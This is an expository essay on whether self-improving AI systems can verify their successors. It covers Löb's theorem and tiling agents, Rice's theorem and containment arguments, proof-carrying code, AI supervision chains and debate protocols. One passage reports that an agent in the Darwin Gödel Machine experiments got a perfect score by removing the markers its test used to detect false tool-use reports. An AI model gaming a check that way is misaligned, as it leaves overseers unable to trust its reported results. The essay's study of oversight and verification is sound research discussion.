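Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The post that announced it, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes tiling agents as agents that will approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats.

Suppose a program controls the valves in a chemical plant and opens one only after proving in F that this is safe. It considers building a faster child that follows the same rule. The parent can read the child's code, so it can prove:

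for every action b, if the child takes b, then □Safe(b).

Before building the child, it needs to prove:

for every action b, if the child takes b, then Safe(b).

The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The parent could work through everything the child might do, but then it would gain little by building a faster child, and it would violate the Vingean principle. If F is sound, the child is safe, but the parent can't prove this in F.

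The obstacle also affects much simpler arrangements. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine with an assistant that only proves theorems. The assistant reports that it has proved A in F. The machine knows that the assistant is reliable and that the proof will pass a check, but it still has to check the proof line by line before acting.

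A designer who trusts F can fix this by letting the machine act on a proof of □A whenever it could act on a proof of A. That does not cover every case. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that, for each starting number, it has a proof that the Goodstein sequence from that number ends. But it can't prove that all Goodstein sequences end, so a machine that needs to prove this before acting would never act.

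Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a more permissive rule, under which an action is acceptable if it is safe or if F proves that it is acceptable. The statement "if F proves that the action is acceptable, then it is acceptable" follows directly from this definition. By Löb's theorem, F therefore proves that every action is acceptable, even unsafe ones such as opening all the valves at once.

The same effect can be useful when a proof makes its conclusion true. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses a program that searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When it plays against a copy of itself, a short enough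 proof that they cooperate would cause them to cooperate. Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that they find such a proof if the limit is high enough. The effect doesn't help the valve controller, because proving that a valve is safe to open does not make it safe.

### Trusting only weaker children

A parent can prove that a system weaker than its own is sound. Let F₀ be Peano arithmetic, let F₁ be F₀ plus axioms stating that whatever F₀ proves is true, let F₂ extend F₁ in the same way, and so on. A parent that uses F₁₀₀ can approve a child that uses F₉₉, which can approve a child that uses F₉₈. After 100 generations, the descendants use F₀ and can approve only children that use something weaker than Peano arithmetic.

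Starting with a system that trusts every Fₙ doesn't help, because the parent still has to choose a particular n for its child. Even if it chooses a trillion, the countdown starts from there. Mathematicians can extend the numbering beyond all the whole numbers, but every descending series still ends after finitely many steps.

Each generation can also prove less mathematics than its parent. F₁ can prove that every Goodstein sequence ends, because F₀ has a separate proof for each starting number and F₁ assumes that what F₀ proves is true. The child uses F₀, so it can't prove this. It might still be faster or have better sensors, but each new model would be able to certify fewer programs than the last, which would be odd for a series of improvements.

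### Ways to keep the demand for proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid the countdown, though neither is a realistic design for an agent. One uses an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each system trusts the next. This fails if the trust is unconditional, because T₀ could take any of its own proofs, add 1 to every index, and get a proof in T₁, which it trusts. T₀ would then trust itself and, by Löb's theorem, prove every statement.

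They therefore made the trust of each Tₙ conditional on n not being the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. An agent can check this for any particular n by calculation, so it always has the trust it needs. But a system based on Peano arithmetic can't prove it for all n, because that would prove set theory consistent, so T₀ can't shift all its proofs up a level. However, T₀ does prove that the condition fails for some n, so an agent using it would conclude that set theory is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false.

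Their other construction adds an unknown whole number κ to the language. If κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude the same statement about κ − 1. For example, if a child proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. The system is consistent because κ could be any number, however large. But the agent never learns what κ is, and it's unclear what planning for an unknown number of safe steps would mean.

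Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The system can always infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. It can then prove, without contradiction, that all its own theorems are assertible. An agent that may act on A may also act on "A is assertible", so it can use its assistant's proofs without checking every line.

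This only works if the original axioms are true. Suppose we start from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. These axioms are consistent, but Weaver shows that the enlarged system proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. Anything follows from 0 = 1, so every safety claim is also assertible, and the agent could take any action. With true axioms, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible.

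Letting the assistant act for itself is harder, because the parent has to approve all the assistant's future judgements in advance. Weaver suggests either forbidding the assistant to act or using an endless series of unknown numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly one larger than the next. Each agent then applies a slightly stricter standard than the one before it, and there is no last agent. Ordinary whole numbers can't descend forever, so this solution is about as strange as those of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Weaver doubts that a standard solution exists.

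The logician Dan Willard weakened arithmetic instead. The systems in his 2001 paper on self-verifying axiom systems take subtraction and division as basic operations and can't prove that every two numbers have a product. They can prove their own consistency for certain restricted kinds of proof. To cover ordinary proofs as well, they must also be unable to prove that every two numbers have a sum. That is a lot to give up, and consistency is still not enough for the parent, which needs to know that what the child proves is true. Willard's systems can't, in general, prove that what they themselves prove is true.

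Ahrenbach's logics drop fact (c). Applied to belief, this fact means that anyone who believes A also believes that they believe A. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include or imply this principle, and Ahrenbach shows that they become inconsistent if they also allow sentences like L. In the replacement logics, an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. This doesn't help the valve controller, because fact (c) is a theorem about F and the controller can't drop it.

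An older paradox that doesn't need fact (c) also affects the replacement logics. They keep the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that an agent knows every theorem of the logic. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know D. But this reasoning proves D, so the agent does know it. Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents has to allow self-referential sentences, so this is a serious problem for the proposal.

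### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. The best-known positive result is from Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016). *Logical Induction* describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities as it sees more theorems. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits.

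They proved that the algorithm eventually trusts its own later beliefs. Very roughly:

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) is more than p) is at least about p.

Suppose the algorithm now gives a conjecture a low probability. Conditional on the algorithm later rating the conjecture above 95 per cent, that probability rises to about 95 per cent or more. This is a weaker version of the step from □A to A that the parent couldn't make.

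The algorithm can assign probabilities to paradoxical sentences about itself, such as "on day n, the algorithm will give this sentence a probability below 80 per cent". Over time, its probabilities for such sentences approach 80 per cent, so closely that no efficient method can tell which side of 80 per cent they will fall on. The algorithm also becomes nearly certain that no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a given limit contains a contradiction, even when that limit grows as fast as any computable function. But its probability that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction at all never approaches 1.

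Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes resources, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The theorem also covers only the algorithm's own later beliefs, not a successor with a different design or the choice of whether to build one.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies that choice for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The agents use *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

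Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, most decision theories imply that you should refuse. An agent that expects to refuse therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no such reason.

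The proof is short if the agent chooses its whole plan for every situation at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, so whatever it could achieve by modifying itself, it could also achieve by behaving as the modified agent would. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at the start and never has to trust a later one.

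An agent that makes one decision at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. Demski and colleagues can rule out such failures by assuming that any action from a better overall plan also looks at least as good by itself. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

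Their main theorem is better, because the agent does not prefer to modify itself even when it knows only that its later decision will maximise expected utility, and not which action it will choose. However, the theorem allows each self-modification to change only one response in one situation. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider the requirement too strong.

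*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the last requirement. If the agent's estimate is off by at most ε, it will prefer a self-modification by at most ε. This is reassuring if, as the agent learns, the errors shrink for every self-modification available to it.

Even a realistic version of these theorems would only address whether an agent keeps its objective, so a builder would still have to make sure the objective was good. An agent that wants to flood the plant and has no wish to change itself also satisfies the definition of tiling.

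### How people verify proof checkers

Mathematicians and engineers already rely on programs that check proofs, and have used some of them to check each other or themselves. HOL Light accepts a theorem only if it passes through a small core of about 400 lines of code. In 2006 its author, John Harrison, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this core that left out the rules for making new definitions. He couldn't prove the full logic consistent within that same logic, so he proved it consistent in a stronger one, which adds an axiom that a very large set exists. He also used the full logic, without the added axiom, to prove the consistency of a weaker version that lacks the axiom of infinity.

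In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light. They proved, down to the machine code, that every theorem Candle produces is valid in higher-order logic. They did the proof in another checker, HOL4, and had to assume that a suitable universe of sets exists. The result also depends on HOL4 being correct and on the processor behaving as it does in their model.

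In 2024 Mario Carneiro described Lean4Lean, a checker for the Lean proof language written in Lean itself. It could check all of Lean's main mathematical library and took 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original checker. Carneiro had begun to prove that Lean4Lean correctly implements Lean's rules, but had not finished. Even with a complete proof, the consistency of those rules would remain an assumption.

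None of this work avoids Löb's theorem, but the theorem is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Users of a program that checks proofs in F worry mostly about bugs, and F may well be able to settle whether the program accepts only valid proofs. Whether F is sound is a separate question, and mathematicians have good reasons to think it is, including many years of use without a contradiction. The valve controller could similarly prove that its child applies the rules of F correctly. Its designer would then have to decide whether the controller may rely on F without a proof that F is sound.

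### Gödel machines with and without proofs

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its environment, its goal and its own code. It switches to a new program only after proving that switching now has a higher expected value than continuing to search. The value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding an even better program, so Schmidhuber argued that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, provided its axioms are true.

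Löb's theorem restricts which rewrites such a machine can approve. Suppose much of a new program's benefit comes from further rewrites, which it will make only after proving that they are good. To count those rewrites as improvements, the machine has to conclude that they will be good because the new program will have proved it. The valve controller could not take this same step. The machine may still be able to approve simpler changes, such as a faster routine with the same results as the old one.

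Working systems use tests to judge successors. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, keeps an archive of coding agents that all use the same language model. It repeatedly picks an agent, has it change its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a benchmark of real software bugs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A separate group, Zhang and colleagues, describes related designs, including one that estimates how good an agent's descendants will be and another that improves the tests along with the agents.

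Tests can give wrong results too. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers also tried to use it to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false reports.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that problems like this can build up. If an agent has a fixed list of possible updates and the test runs each one for a fixed number of steps, the test can reliably find an update with a higher test score. But there is a series of updates in which each one raises the test score and lowers the true score. For example, with each update an agent might learn to solve one more test problem but lose two abilities that nobody tests.

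Moser and colleagues also show that no automatic check can approve all real improvements and nothing else, even if it can use randomness and is allowed occasional errors. A Gödel machine with true axioms avoids approving bad changes by rejecting every change it can't prove good. The Darwin Gödel Machine can approve changes that nobody could prove good, and some of them will be bad.

The Löbian obstacle arises only for an agent that demands proof. People trust calculators, colleagues and their own future judgement without proof that they are sound. A company that trains a new network has no formal system F, and would accept strong evidence that the network is safe.

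The usual reason for wanting a proof that a successor is safe is that small risks add up over many generations. If each successor has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that 1,000 in a row all turn out well is 37 per cent. This is a good reason to want very strong evidence, but a proof would not remove the risk, because its axioms could describe the hardware or the world incorrectly, and its definition of "safe" could differ from what the builder intended. A mistake in that definition would pass to every later generation.

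A builder can also limit how much each successor has to approve. In a comment on *seeking collaborators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a reader suggests working on systems whose learning algorithm keeps a fixed top level while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. Successors would then never have to decide whether to trust a new top level. The builders would have to justify the top level they chose, including for successors much more capable than any they had tested, but they could use any available evidence and would not need to prove it sound from within.

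## Whether any procedure can verify the goals of an arbitrary program

Builders who don't insist on a proof would still like an automatic test that reads a successor's code and reports whether the successor has the intended objective. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that rules out such a test for programs in general:

Let P be a property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have P and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has P.

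To see why, take the program that controls the valves in a chemical plant, and suppose that some tool can tell whether any given controller will ever open all the valves at once. Pick any program T and any input x, and write this controller:

```
def controller(sensor_reading):
    run(T, x)              # has no effect on the plant
    open_all_valves()
```

If T halts on x, the controller then opens every valve. If T runs forever, the controller never reaches its last line. We could therefore use the tool to decide whether T halts on x, for any T and x, which no algorithm can do.

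The same construction works for any P. Suppose a program that runs forever without output lacks P. (If it has P, replace "has" with "lacks" in what follows.) Choose a program g that has P, and write a new program that runs T on x and then does whatever g does. The new program has P exactly when T halts on x.

A subtler controller could run the plant properly while searching in the background for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory, and open every valve if it finds one. This controller is almost certainly safe. But if it is safe, Gödel's second theorem implies that nobody can prove its safety from those axioms. An engineer would reject it anyway, because controlling valves doesn't require that search.

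Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about how code is written, such as the value of 200 that Shannon's chess program gives the king.

### From all programs to one superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper considers a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether a program R will harm humans when the world is in state D. A containment system would run R only if the answer were no. The paper then describes a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and harms humans if the machine halts. If Harm gave the right answer for every choice of Turing machine, it would solve the halting problem.

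This shows only that no single checker works for every program. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that perfect containment is impossible, and that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate.

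In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Sevilla and Burden point out that a builder has to check one particular program. For comparison, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. They add that nobody has to build an AI that runs arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems we want AI to solve are not arbitrary either. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that engineers make reliable calculators even though no general method can tell whether a program behaves like a calculator.

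Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the argument has some force, because the burden of proof is on whoever says an AI is safe. In their view, nobody can meet this burden for a system that can run every program. Highly intelligent systems probably have this ability, and language models already have it if they can store data outside themselves.

But a system can run any program and still have provable properties. A web browser runs programs written by strangers, and if it gives them no access to your files, your files are safe whatever those programs compute. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues works because the harmful operation runs only after the arbitrary computation finishes. A valve controller could safely run any T if T's results could reach the valves only through a routine that never opens more than one at a time. This kind of isolation is harder to arrange for an AI whose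 advice people intend to follow, because the advice itself could do harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use the example of *busy beavers*, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before halting, for a given number of states. At the time, people believed that about 40 five-state machines would run forever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, confirming that the five-state busy beaver is a machine found in 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. Although no algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of states, it was still possible to identify the one for five.

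### Building only what passes

A verifier may also answer "don't know". It is *sound* if every program it approves is safe, and *complete* if it approves every safe program. Rice's theorem implies that no verifier that always gives an answer can be both. Such a verifier can still be sound, so the errors that Alfonseca and colleagues expect need not include wrong approvals.

For example, a verifier could approve a valve controller only if its code contains a single command to open a valve, with a check immediately before it that all the other valves are closed. The verifier must also confirm that the program cannot skip the check or change its own code. This takes very little computation, and no controller that passes will ever open two valves at once. But the verifier will also reject many safe controllers, including the one that searches for contradictions in set theory.

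Every sound verifier that always answers misses infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add a list of them to the verifier and make it complete, which Rice's theorem rules out. But a builder needs only one program that passes and does the job well. We can't tell from Rice's theorem whether such a program exists for a job as broad as running a company or doing scientific research.

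### Designs that always halt

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AIs entirely from a few components proven to have the desired property, using a few ways of combining them that are proven to preserve it. Every AI built this way also has the property, and the number of possible designs is infinite.

They stress halting most. A typical neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always halts. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might not halt, so developers limit the number of steps. An agent that calls the model in a loop needs another limit, such as a counter that eventually forces it into a final state.

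A builder can then add a filter to any model that halts. The filter uses a judge function J, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If J rejects the model's output, the system replaces it with a dummy output that J accepts, so every output of the whole system satisfies J.

Scientific Reports published this work in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, but halting alone doesn't make alignment decidable. For example, a controller might take a whole number n, run a program T for n steps, and open every valve if T has halted by then. This controller always halts, but it opens every valve for some n if and only if T halts. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary T halts, none can decide whether an arbitrary controller of this type is safe for every n.

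The preprint avoids this problem by fixing the length of the input. If every input has L bits, a computer can in principle check all 2^L of them. A 1,000-bit input, which is about 125 characters, has more than 10^300 possible values. Melo and colleagues accept that checking them all is impractical, which is one reason they prefer the filter. They also accept that their guarantee for single outputs does not extend to an agent that acts repeatedly. For instance, if a judge considers each command separately and approves opening any single valve, the controller could open all the valves one after another. The most important limitation is that they take J as given.

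Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers that halting changes the difficulty but doesn't remove it. He agrees that exhaustive search can settle whether an AI is safe in any one finite hardware configuration. But he argues that a guarantee has to cover all finite configurations, because nobody knows which one the AI will produce when it modifies itself. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can tell, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures.

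This is another theorem about a whole family of questions. People often prove a particular statement for every finite size, for example that a sorting program puts lists of any length in order. And self-modification can give a machine with fixed memory only finitely many configurations. There may be far too many to search, but a proof can cover them all without checking each one.

### Gumbau Mezquita's three claims

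The best-known part of his paper is probably the trilemma that no verifier for general AI can be sound, complete and tractable (fast enough to use) all at once. He argues that this holds even in finite settings, where checking the worst cases is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it. He uses chess as an example.

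Under the trilemma, a builder can still give up completeness and keep the other two properties. Perfect chess is out of reach, but it is easy to verify that Shannon's program makes only legal moves. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that methods like this exist, including *shielding*, in which a simple monitor blocks forbidden actions, and methods that restrict how far ahead the AI plans or cut it off from outside networks. He calls them "mandatory structural sacrifices", and the practical disagreement is about how much they limit what the AI can do.

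His second claim is about self-modification. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version of a program into the next. Φ *preserves the status* of a program if the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether Φ preserves its status, given these conditions:

- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
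- What the next version computes depends only on what the current version computes, and not on how its code is written.

Under these conditions, "Φ preserves its status" is a property that depends only on a program's outputs, and some programs have it while others don't, so Rice's theorem applies to it directly.

Gumbau Mezquita wrongly concludes that even when we know the current version of a system is safe, no algorithm can determine in advance whether the next one will be, unless the system has stopped changing what it computes. His own example is a counterexample. It counts a program as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ replaces each program with one that answers no input except possibly 0. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe therefore knows that the next one won't be. The question is undecidable only because we may not know whether the current version is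 safe.

He also acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if Φ can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though he expects this restriction to reduce its capacity for self-improvement. Suppose a chess program revises its scoring formula after every game but cannot change its list of legal moves. It can keep changing its play indefinitely without ever making an illegal move. A builder can therefore let a system change itself and still guarantee some of its behavior.

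Gumbau Mezquita's remaining claim is that no plan for using AIs to oversee stronger AIs can work. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the AI it checks sees only part of that AI's behaviour, so the AI can misbehave unobserved. A supervisor of equal power is itself a general AI that modifies itself, so it needs its own supervisor, and the chain never ends.

In his proof, however, the weaker supervisor learns about a program only by observing it on a limited set of inputs. For any finite set of tests, someone can write a program that passes them all and misbehaves on all other inputs, which is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. But a supervisor that reads code can reach conclusions about infinitely many inputs, just as a person can prove that trial division always finds the right factors of a number.

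The theorem assumes that each stronger supervisor keeps rewriting itself in ways that could make it unreliable. But a builder can prohibit changes to a supervisor. The chain of supervisors can also end in something small and fixed that people can inspect, like the core of HOL Light.

### Programs that come with proofs

In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code*, a way to run code from strangers safely. The recipient of a program decides what conditions it must satisfy, and the supplier must attach a proof that it satisfies them. The supplier acts as the *prover*, the party that gives evidence to a verifier and may be untrusted and stronger than the verifier.

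Suppose the rule is that a program may not read memory outside a table with 100 entries, numbered 0 to 99. The program adds up the entries, using a counter i that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 until it reaches 100. The process has three steps:

1. The recipient's software reads the code and works out what needs proof. In this case, i must be between 0 and 99 whenever the program reads entry i.
2. The supplier provides a helpful fact, that i is between 0 and 100 at the start of every pass through the loop, and proves it. It is true at the beginning, and each pass keeps it true. The program reads an entry only if i is not yet 100, so the rule follows.
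3. A simple checker goes through the proof line by line, and the recipient runs the program only if every line is correct.

The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or know how the supplier found the proof. If someone alters the program in transit, step 1 will usually produce different requirements and the old proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the rule.

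Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI under this regime could not take a safe action if the proof of its safety were too long, and would have to stop for a new check each time it modified itself. Both drawbacks are real, and their severity depends on how hard the proofs are to produce.

Formal proofs about programs used to be very hard to produce. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes the verification, down to machine code, of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a computer). The work took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues could reasonably write that formal verification was available only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains.

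Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the project automatically turned these tests into formal statements, which Claude had to prove for every input of up to 64 megabytes. There are about 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to check one by one.

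EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts their length at 180 million lines. At the seL4 project's rate, writing them would have taken 18,000 person-years, although line counts are a poor measure because machine-written proofs may be much longer than they need to be. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

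The proof checker Rocq can check every step, so nobody has to read 180 million lines or trust Claude. Users do have to trust Rocq and the model of the processor. They also have to make sure that the statements Claude proved are the ones they care about, because a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

### The missing specification

These proofs were possible because a programmer can define a crash or a memory error exactly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* likewise reports that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people had to review over dozens of rounds. A proof cannot guarantee that a formal statement matches what its author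 intended, and for a full cryptographic protocol the statement alone can run to a thousand lines.

There is no agreed formal definition of "has the intended goals". The function Harm, the judge J and the safety property in Gumbau Mezquita's theorems are all placeholders for this missing definition. Rice's theorem applies only once someone has chosen a definite property.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that any definition could be final. A person's instructions, intentions, preferences and values differ and can conflict. People also disagree, and their values change over time, partly through contact with AI. Großmann accepts that a builder can specify narrow targets, such as a list of approved actions for an agent. Großmann also argues that alignment is unsolvable even with a fixed target, but part of the support comes from worst-case hardness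 results, which Großmann agrees do not apply to every restricted system. How much work it would take to prove that a trained network is aligned is a separate question.

Even a simple goal can be hard to specify. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns in training to find a red square in a labyrinth. It may have learned to solve labyrinths, or it may have learned to seek out red, in which case it might paint the ground red once it gets some paint. A builder could state formally, and perhaps prove, that the robot reaches the red square in every labyrinth up to a certain size, but this would be true of either robot. To distinguish them, the statement would have to cover what the robot does with paint and anything else it might find outside the labyrinth.

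## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

Proof-carrying code works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Many other problems are like this. Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and 66 add up to exactly 103. Anyone given the answer "14, 31 and 58" can confirm it with two additions. Without it, they may have to try many of the 64 possible selections. With 200 numbers, the best known methods take roughly 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, but checking a proposed selection takes fewer than 200 additions.

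This problem, Subset Sum, belongs to a class that computer scientists call *NP*. A family of yes-or-no questions is in NP if every question whose answer is yes has a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The class *P* contains the families that a program can answer in polynomial time with no witness. Everything in P is also in NP, because the checker can work out the answer without the witness. Whether P equals NP has been an open question since the 1970s. If they are equal, finding an answer is feasible whenever checking one is, but most computer scientists believe they differ.

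The definition of NP requires short, checkable evidence only for "yes" answers. For example, no selection from the six numbers above adds up to 100. A list of all 64 sums would prove this, but with 200 numbers the list would be too long to write out, and nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would always work instead.

Beliefs about how hard it is to find answers can be wrong. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the *exponential time hypothesis*. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. The hypothesis is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above 0. In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs that it is false. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm gives nothing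 new for Subset Sum and is far from a fast method for all of NP. It also has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier limited to polynomial time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random, because if the prover could foresee them all, it could write out its answers in advance, and the conversation would be no better than an ordinary witness.

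The main technique is the *sum-check protocol*. Consider the statement "x or y", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It is true in three of the four possible cases. The formula f(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 in those three cases and 0 in the other, so adding up its four values counts the true cases. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 4:

1. The verifier asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x. The correct reply is x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to only 3, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 2x + 1 instead, because 1 + 3 = 4.
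2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and substitutes it for x. The prover's formula gives 15. The verifier now asks for f(7, y) as a formula in y. The correct reply is 7 − 6y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. The prover needs 15, so it sends 7 + y.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, for y. The prover's formula gives 12. The verifier calculates f(7, 5) = 7 + 5 − 35 = −23 and rejects the claim.

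An honest prover always passes, but a dishonest one has to send a wrong formula. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the wrong formula matches the right one for at most one of the 101 numbers. The chance that the lie goes undetected is therefore at most about 2 per cent, and a wider range of numbers makes it smaller. With 50 variables, there would be about 10^15 cases to add up, but the verifier would need only 50 rounds and one final calculation.

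The same protocol can show that a total is 0, meaning that no case satisfies some condition, even if this fact has no short witness. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that every problem in *PSPACE* has an interactive proof. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

These proofs have two drawbacks for someone checking an AI. The prover may need an astronomical amount of time, and the question has to be an explicit formula, because the verifier evaluates it at values like x = 7 as well as at true and false. This rules out questions that depend on a person's opinion, such as whether an essay is good. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) addresses both problems with single-prover protocols that are efficient for both prover and verifier and cover computations that consult an outside judge.

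### Debates between two provers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different solution, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human decides who wins. The paper analyses the idea by replacing the human with a polynomial-time program. If only one debater speaks, the judge can settle questions in NP, because the debater can supply a witness for the judge to check. If the other debater may reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that works against every y?" Each further turn adds another quantifier. The paper proves that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the correct answer when both debaters play optimally.

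One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25. She has to split her total, so she says 15 are below 50 and 11 are above. The first number is correct, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to split that one too. After at most seven splits, Alice is left with a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge works out that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

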